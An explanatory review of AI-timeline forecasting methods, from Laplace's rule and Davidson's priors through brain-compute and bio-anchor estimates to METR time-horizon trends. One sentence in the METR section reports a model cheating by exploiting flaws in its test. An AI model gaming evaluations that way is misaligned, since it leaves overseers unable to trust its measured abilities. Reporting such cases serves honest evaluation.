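Tom Davidson explained what is wrong with the 16% in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, the chance of success in the first year is 50%. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance (10/11) of AGI within ten years. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper. When it was finished in 2003, the rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing within a year.

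Failures gradually reduce this initial optimism but do not remove it. In Laplace's formula, past failures are the only reason to doubt success next year. But people in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, which was that ambitious research usually takes decades.

The unit of time also affects the estimate in the early years. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of AGI in the first decade from 91% to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*.

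The choice of starting year can matter even more. Starting in 1945, with the first digital computer, lowers the 2001 figure from 16% to 14%. A forecaster might instead start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, on the grounds that earlier attempts had no real chance. A forecast made in 2001 would then count only one year of failure, and the chance of success by 2010 would rise to 82% (9/11). Vinge and Moravec thought hardware was the main obstacle, so they could have defended this starting year. In 2026 the same two starting years give 11% and 27% for the next decade. The gap has narrowed because the years since 2000 count as failures under both.

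### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster has to justify. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/G, then after n years without it, the chance that it is built in the next m years is m/(n + m + G − 1). Setting G to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

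He chose G by looking at several reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. One was ambitious goals of scientific fields. He listed 11 that researchers had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, but the list leaves out the failures, so he also gave a more cautious estimate. Another was technologies that transformed work and society, and he counted perhaps two in history. A third was mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. These were his best data, but he thought conjectures resembled AGI the least. The table applies his first-year chances to the same two periods as before.

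| Source of the first-year chance | First-year chance | By 2010, seen from 2001 | By 2036, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 2 | 16% | 12% |
| Scientific goals, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies, upper limit | 1 in 130 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Scientific goals, cautious estimate | 1 in 300 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
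| Scientific goals, lower limit | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Davidson preferred a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which makes the 2001 figure about a sixth of Laplace's. With chances this low, the two columns are almost the same, because someone who expected to wait centuries would not be surprised by 25 more years of failure. The starting year matters less for the same reason.

He then questioned whether a calendar year is the right unit. A year in which thousands of people work on AI with huge computers should count for more than a year in the 1960s. He therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had put in, and as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. His estimates for AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, were:

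| One trial | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest computation | 15% | 2–25% |

The estimates rise because both inputs were growing quickly. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. For computation, he started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, and assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He also expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper. Under these assumptions, the largest computation would grow by a factor of between 2,000 and 2 million in 16 years. Giving half the weight to a recent starting point also accounts for part of the increase to 15%.

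Davidson combined the three versions, gave a 10% initial chance to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He thought reasonable people could get anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

A commenter under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success would help estimate the chances for later ones. Davidson agreed that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. It implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year than in any later one. He tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about fifty years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. But he had set both models to the same chance of success in the first hundred years, so the test supports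 the shape of his curve without reducing the uncertainty about the first-trial probability.

### How the evidence since 2021 changes the estimate

Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. His method gives the lower figure for someone who knows only that five more years have passed without AGI.

The method deliberately leaves out everything people in 2026 know about what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Now it probably makes them too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, with central estimates from the markets and models now in the 2030s. In AI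 Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. These methods are not fully independent, since everyone using them was watching the same AI systems improve.

The count of trials needs updating too. If AI already makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, a count of human researcher-years misses much of the effort. However, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* points out that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Davidson later built a different kind of model, which estimates the computing power AGI requires and how AI would speed up research, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

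### "AI has always been twenty years away"

Taken literally, the common argument that AI has always been twenty years away, and so still is, gives AI an even chance of arriving by 2046. That is hardly a sceptical forecast, though people use the argument against any near date. The forecast could stay at twenty years right up until AI arrives. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a 3.4% chance of decaying each year will eventually decay, but until then it always has an even chance of decaying within the next twenty years, however long it has lasted.

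Sceptics usually argue that the predicted date will keep receding, and under Laplace's rule it does. After n years of failure, the rule gives an even chance of success within the next n + 1 years. Its median date was therefore 2047 when calculated in 2001 and is 2097 in 2026, a delay of 50 years after 25 more years of failure. But the calculation assumes that all those years were equally good opportunities to build AI.

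*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns against taking 100 mg, but the patient takes it anyway and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor's warnings may be wrong several times before a dose does harm. The earlier wrong warnings are poor evidence that the next dose is safe, because the next dose is higher.

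The essay also shows how little a few failures should change anyone's mind. Suppose one theory gives an event a 2% chance on each occasion, another gives it no chance, and both theories start out equally likely. By the essay's calculation, the first theory still has a probability of 48.5% after three occasions without the event. Seventy such occasions would cut it to about 20%, so a long run of failures does matter if the conditions stay the same. But if AI had no real chance before 2016 and has had a 2% chance each year since, only the 11 years from 2016 to 2026 count, and the first theory still has a probability of about 44%.

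A forecaster can abuse this reply, because something has always changed since the last missed date. To be convincing, the forecaster has to say which input was missing and how much of it AI needs. Changing inputs can also strengthen the case against AI. If progress depends on computation, the growth in computation since 1956 counts as thousands of failed trials.

Davidson's calculation also shows that a very low estimate must come mostly from the starting assumption rather than from the failures so far. Someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in the first year would, after 64 years of failure, lower that only to 1 in 1,064 for the next year. A sceptic who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% therefore needs some other reason to think AGI was always likely to take about a thousand years.

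### "Every past forecaster was wrong"

Until superintelligence arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong by definition, and no other forecast can be judged yet. This weakens another argument, based on past forecasts instead of years, that a new forecaster will be wrong because every earlier one was.

Past AI forecasts that failed all did so for the same reason, that AI had not arrived, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Laplace's rule treats them as separate when it gives the next forecast a 1 in 22 chance after twenty failures. Finding another person who predicted 2010 would reveal nothing new about AI. The record of past predictions is more useful for judging methods. If forecasts extrapolated from hardware were consistently too early, the next such forecast deserves less trust.

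Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could choose a different group of forecasters. Todd found that AI experts had recently underestimated progress, so a forecaster who started from that record would move dates earlier. The history of the world economy also suggests earlier dates than Davidson's reference classes do. *Where AI forecasting stands today* compares his 20% chance of AGI by 2100 with a projection of past economic growth that implies growth above 30% a year by 2043–2065. Growth that fast is a different event from AGI, but many people expect AGI to cause it.

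No rule determines which reference class is right, and AGI fits several, as a scientific goal, a technology that would transform work, and the subject of many failed predictions. The term "outside view" has also become vague, because, as *Inside/Outside View* notes, people now use it for more than reference classes. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a post called *Taboo "Outside View"*. Naming the reference class is clearer, and it lets readers see how much the answer changes with a different one.

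### The base rate's place in the chain

The base rate determines how strong the later evidence has to be. To justify an even chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster who starts from 2.6%, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1 in 300, needs evidence about 37 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's 12% needs evidence only seven times as likely. This is a high standard for a single argument about the brain or about chips, but several independent measurements could meet it together.

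A base rate cannot pick out a particular year. If each calendar year counts as a trial, the next year is always the most likely one, and the probability declines slowly after that, so the method could never produce a forecast that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070. Davidson's figures also don't cover the step from AGI to superintelligence.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who chose a high first-year chance because AI research was growing quickly should not raise the estimate again by counting trials in researcher-years. Davidson considers extrapolation more useful than a base rate where people can measure progress towards a goal directly, as engineers can with the number of transistors on a chip.

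## Estimating the computing power required

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have used the growth of computing power to estimate when human-level AI will be built. They estimate how much computation human-level thought needs, project when someone will be able to afford it, and add time for developing the software. They base the computation estimate on the human brain, the only known system that thinks at a human level.

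### From the retina to a date

Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its calculations better than those of any other part of the brain. Robot-vision programs do some of the same work, such as finding the edges of objects, so he used them to estimate how much computing power the retina's work requires. He then scaled this up to the whole brain and got about 10 trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) operations per second. Moravec expected a supercomputer of that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI at around the same time.

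By Moravec's figure, computers were powerful enough about ten years before his date of 2010, but in 2010 no AI was close to human level. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) put the fastest supercomputer of the day at about 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second, although Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue gives 2008 as the year the hardware became powerful enough.

Moravec had meanwhile raised his estimate to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used this as a lower figure and calculated an upper one by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup>. The two figures differ so much because many neurons fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a computer might not have to copy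 that repetition.

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Supercomputers had to become 67 times faster to reach the lower estimate and 67,000 times faster to reach the upper one. Bostrom considered two doubling times for computing power, 12 and 18 months.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings from 1997 | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's published range |
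|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015–2024 |

His published dates are up to about two years later than his starting point implies, but this matters less than the gap between the rows. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so it moves the date by ten years if computing power doubles every 12 months and by fifteen if it doubles every 18. The method is very attractive because even an error that large in estimating the brain's computing power moves the hardware date by only that many years.

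A forecaster also has to decide whether to count the fastest supercomputers or the machines AI researchers actually use. In 2000, by Bostrom's figures, a good personal computer was about 10,000 times slower than the best supercomputer. If speeds doubled every 18 months, personal computers would take about twenty years to match that supercomputer. Moravec had blamed this kind of gap for the slow progress of AI. In the mid-1960s researchers had used machines costing $10 million, but by the 1990s many worked on personal computers costing a few thousand, so the computing power available to them hardly changed even though chips improved enormously. Bostrom therefore allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get access to machines as fast as the best supercomputers.

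Bostrom's software estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that by 2012, about fifteen years away, neuroscientists might know enough about how the brain learns and how it is wired at birth. The hardware estimate also depends on software, because the lower figure applies only if programmers can replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with something that needs much less computation. Bostrom warned that they might not learn how to do this until after they had built a human-level AI. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Even without better software, he wrote in 2000, chips that doubled in speed every two years would let such an AI think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years.

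### What Bostrom's postscripts changed

Bostrom added four postscripts between 1998 and 2008. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, more than his lower figure, and research on hearing had produced another estimate of about 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. But a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail implied that a whole brain would need about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Copying the brain at that level of detail would take 7.6 more doublings of computing power, which moves the latest date in the table from 2021 to 2033.

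The American supercomputer Summit passed 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second in 2018, within the range of dates Bostrom had forecast for his upper figure. His hardware forecast was therefore good, but his software forecast was not, because neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning method by 2012. AI developers instead trained large networks with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. In 1998 Bostrom had thought that backpropagation worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons.

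"How Long Before Superintelligence?" outlines the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. In the 2008 postscript, Bostrom wrote that he had meant to give only the arguments in favour, and that he thought superintelligence had less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, which is seven years away. If it hasn't arrived by then, he will have been wrong about the software, but his probability estimate won't have been wrong, since he considered this outcome more likely.

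### From running a mind to training one

Moravec and Bostrom estimated how much computation it takes to run a mind. But developers have to train a modern AI before it can run, and training takes vastly more computation than producing an answer. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A speech-recognition model, for example, guesses what someone said in a recording, receives the right answer, and repeats this millions of times.

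The simplest way to convert the brain's operations per second into a total for training is to treat growing up as training. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 32. At Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, the brain will have performed 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations by then. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If the lowest estimate were right and AI learned as efficiently as the brain, GPT-3 should have been comparable to an adult, which it plainly was not.

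Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train "transformative AI". She used this term for a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. The concept is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, but it is not the same as either. She released the forecast in September 2020 with a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, in which she warned that her numbers were still very much in flux.

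Cotra did not know which biological process to compare with AI training, so she used several, which she called biological anchors. *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, lists her median estimate of the computing power required under each anchor and the weight she gave it. The last column below is a simplified calculation from her growth rates.

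| Anchor | Operations to train the model, with 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 2032 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% | 2042 |
| Genome: a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 2044 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2048 |
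| Neural network, long tasks | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% | 2055 |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2065 |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – |

The lifetime anchor is higher than the billion-second calculation because Cotra expected engineers to be less efficient than nature. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

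Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors. They assume a model that does about as much computation as the brain to process the same amount of information, then multiply that computation by the amount of training. The result depends heavily on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. (This differs from METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model.) The effect of a change is clear immediately if the model predicts the next word, but might take months to become clear if it runs a company.

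For example, suppose a brain-sized model performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations for each second of experience and needs 22 trillion training examples, each nine hours long. Training would then take about 7 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations, which is within a factor of five of Cotra's median for medium tasks. If each example lasted thirty seconds, the total would be about a thousand times smaller. Cotra considered example lengths, or "horizons", from one second to a billion seconds, and regarded the choice among them as her largest source of uncertainty.

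She then estimated how quickly the requirement would become affordable.

1. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
2. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million.
3. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

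Together, the long-run rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year (2<sup>1/2.5</sup> × 2<sup>1/2.5</sup> × 2<sup>1/2</sup>). The medium-task anchor is 10<sup>11</sup> times the computation used for GPT-3. Effective compute would take about 28 years to grow by that factor, which gives 2048. The calculation ignores the rapid rise in spending before 2025 and the limits on later growth, which would delay the evolution anchor by decades.

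Cotra's full model gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for very early dates, because regulation or some other obstacle could intervene, and too low for late ones, because by then researchers would probably have found other ways to build it.

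### The input that was wrong

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had previously assumed that a transformative model must do almost everything a remote worker can do. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting AI would soon automate the rest. Such a model might also learn from short coding tasks, which made the anchors that required less computing power more plausible. She repeatedly underestimated AI abilities. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she found that her predictions for software engineering, made only weeks earlier, were already much too conservative.

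Readers of Cotra's 2022 update noticed that her yearly probability of transformative AI dropped from nearly 4% just before 2040 to 1% afterwards. Cotra replied that developers could increase their spending quickly while it was still low, but not once each model cost tens of billions of dollars. If the boom ended without transformative AI, each further year would add less computation and so less chance of success. This is why forecasts based on computation often concentrate their probability in the next few years and then have a long tail.

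Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were fairly close. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3 times.

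Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation required to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark directly but cannot do the same for a model that nobody has built. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

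Changing this one input from 1.3 to 3 moves the medium-task date in the simplified calculation from 2048 to 2035. Alexander puts total growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year, which moves the date to 2031. At that rate the brain estimate matters much less, because growth covers a factor of 1,000 in three years, compared with almost eight at Cotra's rate. Even the compute required by the evolution anchor would be affordable by 2037 if developers could keep up the pace.

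The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a human childhood. If affordable computation grows 10.7-fold a year, that amount became affordable in 2024, but no AI had changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution by then. Either training such an AI takes more computation, as Cotra thought likely, or being able to afford the computation is not enough to produce one.

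Alexander also reports that a rerun of Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's, gives AGI in 2030 with the new measurements. In the rerun, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), the measurements of computing power account for only roughly half of the shift. Its estimate of growth, 12 times a year instead of the 2.5 in Davidson's model, moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Its central result, late 2028, also depends on the assumption that AI systems at the end of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a judgement that the post's author admits is hard to ground in data. The 2030 date comes from averaging this result with faster and slower scenarios.

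The original model gave dates this early less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra entered single values for important rates, such as algorithmic progress, instead of ranges. If she had allowed for progress anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times a year, the model would have given the early 2030s a much higher probability.

### Yudkowsky's objection

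Yudkowsky thought the method was mistaken, whatever numbers went into it. In his 2021 dialogue, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. The amount of computation the brain uses reveals little about what an unknown design would need, because the brain is only one design, and evolution produced it without any understanding.

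Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in different ways. They use computation in different ways too. He thinks comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows enough about either one to see the differences.

Cotra had tried to account for growing knowledge by assuming that the computing power required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past and considered the result absurd. At that rate, algorithms would have become roughly 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone using 2006 methods with 50 times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged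 107 small models, because nobody knew how to get much better results by training one large model. Deep learning gave researchers a new way to use computing power, rather than steadily reducing the amount that older methods needed.

A 2022 discovery by researchers at DeepMind illustrates his point. They found that developers could get better models from the same amount of computation by making them smaller and training them on more data. This pushed Cotra's forecast later, because she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. As a commenter under Cotra's update complained, it makes little sense for a more efficient way of training AI to delay its arrival.

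The dialogue is less consistent about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky calls the estimate meaningless but also expects AGI well before 2050. His imaginary opponent asks how he can know that a meaningless number is too high. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair, but replies that the biological estimate provides very little information and that he has other reasons to think 2050 is too late.

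Kokotajlo defended the framework soon after Cotra released it. In a comment under the *Draft report*, he argued that it assumes very little, because anyone who disagrees with an input can change it. For instance, someone who thinks data will run out before computing power can raise the estimate of the computing power required and make it fall more slowly over time. He recalls adjusting each parameter himself and getting a median of about 2030. Critics reply that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, the date may just reflect the user's intuition. Kokotajlo answers that working through the model changed his intuitions. His answer is partly fair, but it means that readers should judge the inputs and not treat a date as more credible because it came from the framework.

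In his 2026 review, Alexander sided with Cotra on method. AI had improved mostly through more computation and measurable gains in efficiency, as she assumed, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. The strange anchors had little effect because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one would have given nearly the same result. Developers have also taken the broad kind of network behind GPT-3 well beyond GPT-3's level, although Yudkowsky had suspected that its design would stop improving not far past that point.

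*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this defence, arguing that averaging estimates reduces random errors but does not help if the estimator has no reliable way to produce any of them. An economist who gave a tenth of the probability to the Second Coming and another tenth to the arrival of aliens would not reassure a prime minister by saying that the two cancelled out. The post also argues that progress sped up because of test-time compute, which means letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. By one estimate it cites, training GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much computation as training GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter objects that longer calculation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

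The evidence since 2021 partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge was the weak point in Cotra's forecast, because her largest error was about algorithmic progress. But he thought nobody could plot that progress, and Epoch AI has now measured it for several years. Those measurements describe improvements to deep learning, so a forecaster could not use them to foresee a different method that needed a thousand times less computation, or a barrier that no amount of computation could overcome.

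### A bound on the hardware

In a follow-up to his Cold Takes explanation, Karnofsky defended a more modest use of biological anchors, for "bounding, not pinpointing" AI timelines. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach. If it would work with a certain amount of computation, AI should arrive no later than the year a developer can afford and use that much. A cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. Epoch AI likewise calls the result a "soft upper bound".

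The bound holds only if the brute-force approach works. In *Biological anchors external review* (2022), Lin doubts this even for the evolution anchor, which seems the safest because evolution did produce human intelligence. Lin points out that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible AI designs that is small enough to search efficiently and includes one capable of AGI. A developer with all the computation that evolution used might therefore search the wrong set of designs and find nothing.

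The bound also depends on money. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that training runs can keep growing at their present rate only until about 2030. After that, a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next model, and a similar amount to offer it to customers. If AI needs only 100 times more computation than the largest models use now, developers may reach that amount before growth slows. If it needs a billion times more, the date depends on budgets and chip prices decades from now, which are hard to predict from the rates of the 2020s.

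A forecaster cannot turn the bound into a date by adding a fixed delay for software, because the length of the delay depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power they believe. Computers reached Moravec's 1988 figure in about 2000, and twenty years later the leading language model, GPT-3, was still far from human level. By Bostrom's upper figure, the hardware had been ready for only two years at that point.

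## Extending measured trends in AI ability

Many forecasters extend a measured trend in AI's abilities instead of estimating how much computing power AI needs. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

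1. The researchers collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the model has to pick out a certain type of file from a list of four. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
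2. They hired professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks. The average time of the successful attempts became the length of the task. For 21 tasks without such attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>), where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then succeed on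 80% of one-hour tasks, 36% of ten-hour tasks and 12% of fifty-hour tasks.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though AI usually finishes several times faster. The model succeeds at about half of such tasks on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also excludes long tasks that people could easily divide up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

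### The trend and its revisions

The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it had doubled every 207 days, with a margin of error of roughly 19%. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. The newest models were above the trend line, which suggested that growth had sped up.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found faster recent growth. The last column below converts each doubling time into growth per year.

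| Version | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of this change came from the new tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new suite is better, but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

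The suite also had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she did not take the number literally, because the model could already do nearly everything in the suite. In May METR estimated about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks.

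On November 20, 2026, METR extended the range of its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task AI can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours by about July 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended an earlier, slower trend and expected a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

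Two reanalyses suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took on the tasks, including failed attempts that METR had left out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. It could not test whether METR had put its best people on the hardest tasks, which would affect the growth rate too.

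*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easier range between early 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. This may explain part of the fast growth since 2023, but it cannot explain the growth from five hours to a week during 2026.

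### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of three hours in December 2026, and the event requires a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 667, or 9.4 doublings. Raising the requirement to three working years adds 1.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.8 years (autumn 2029) | 3.3 years (spring 2030) |
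| 4 months | 3.1 years (early 2030) | 3.7 years (summer 2030) |
| 7 months | 5.5 years (mid-2032) | 6.4 years (spring 2033) |

A starting horizon of three hours at 80% success is plausible but has not been measured. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under three hours. At the ratio of about five that METR found in 2025, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours, which would bring the dates forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

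An error in the growth rate therefore shifts the forecast by years, compared with months for an error in the starting level. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at four months per doubling. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date when AI reaches a time horizon of one working year by 28 months. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing METR's new suite and newly tested models. That change alone moved the same milestone about 14 months earlier.

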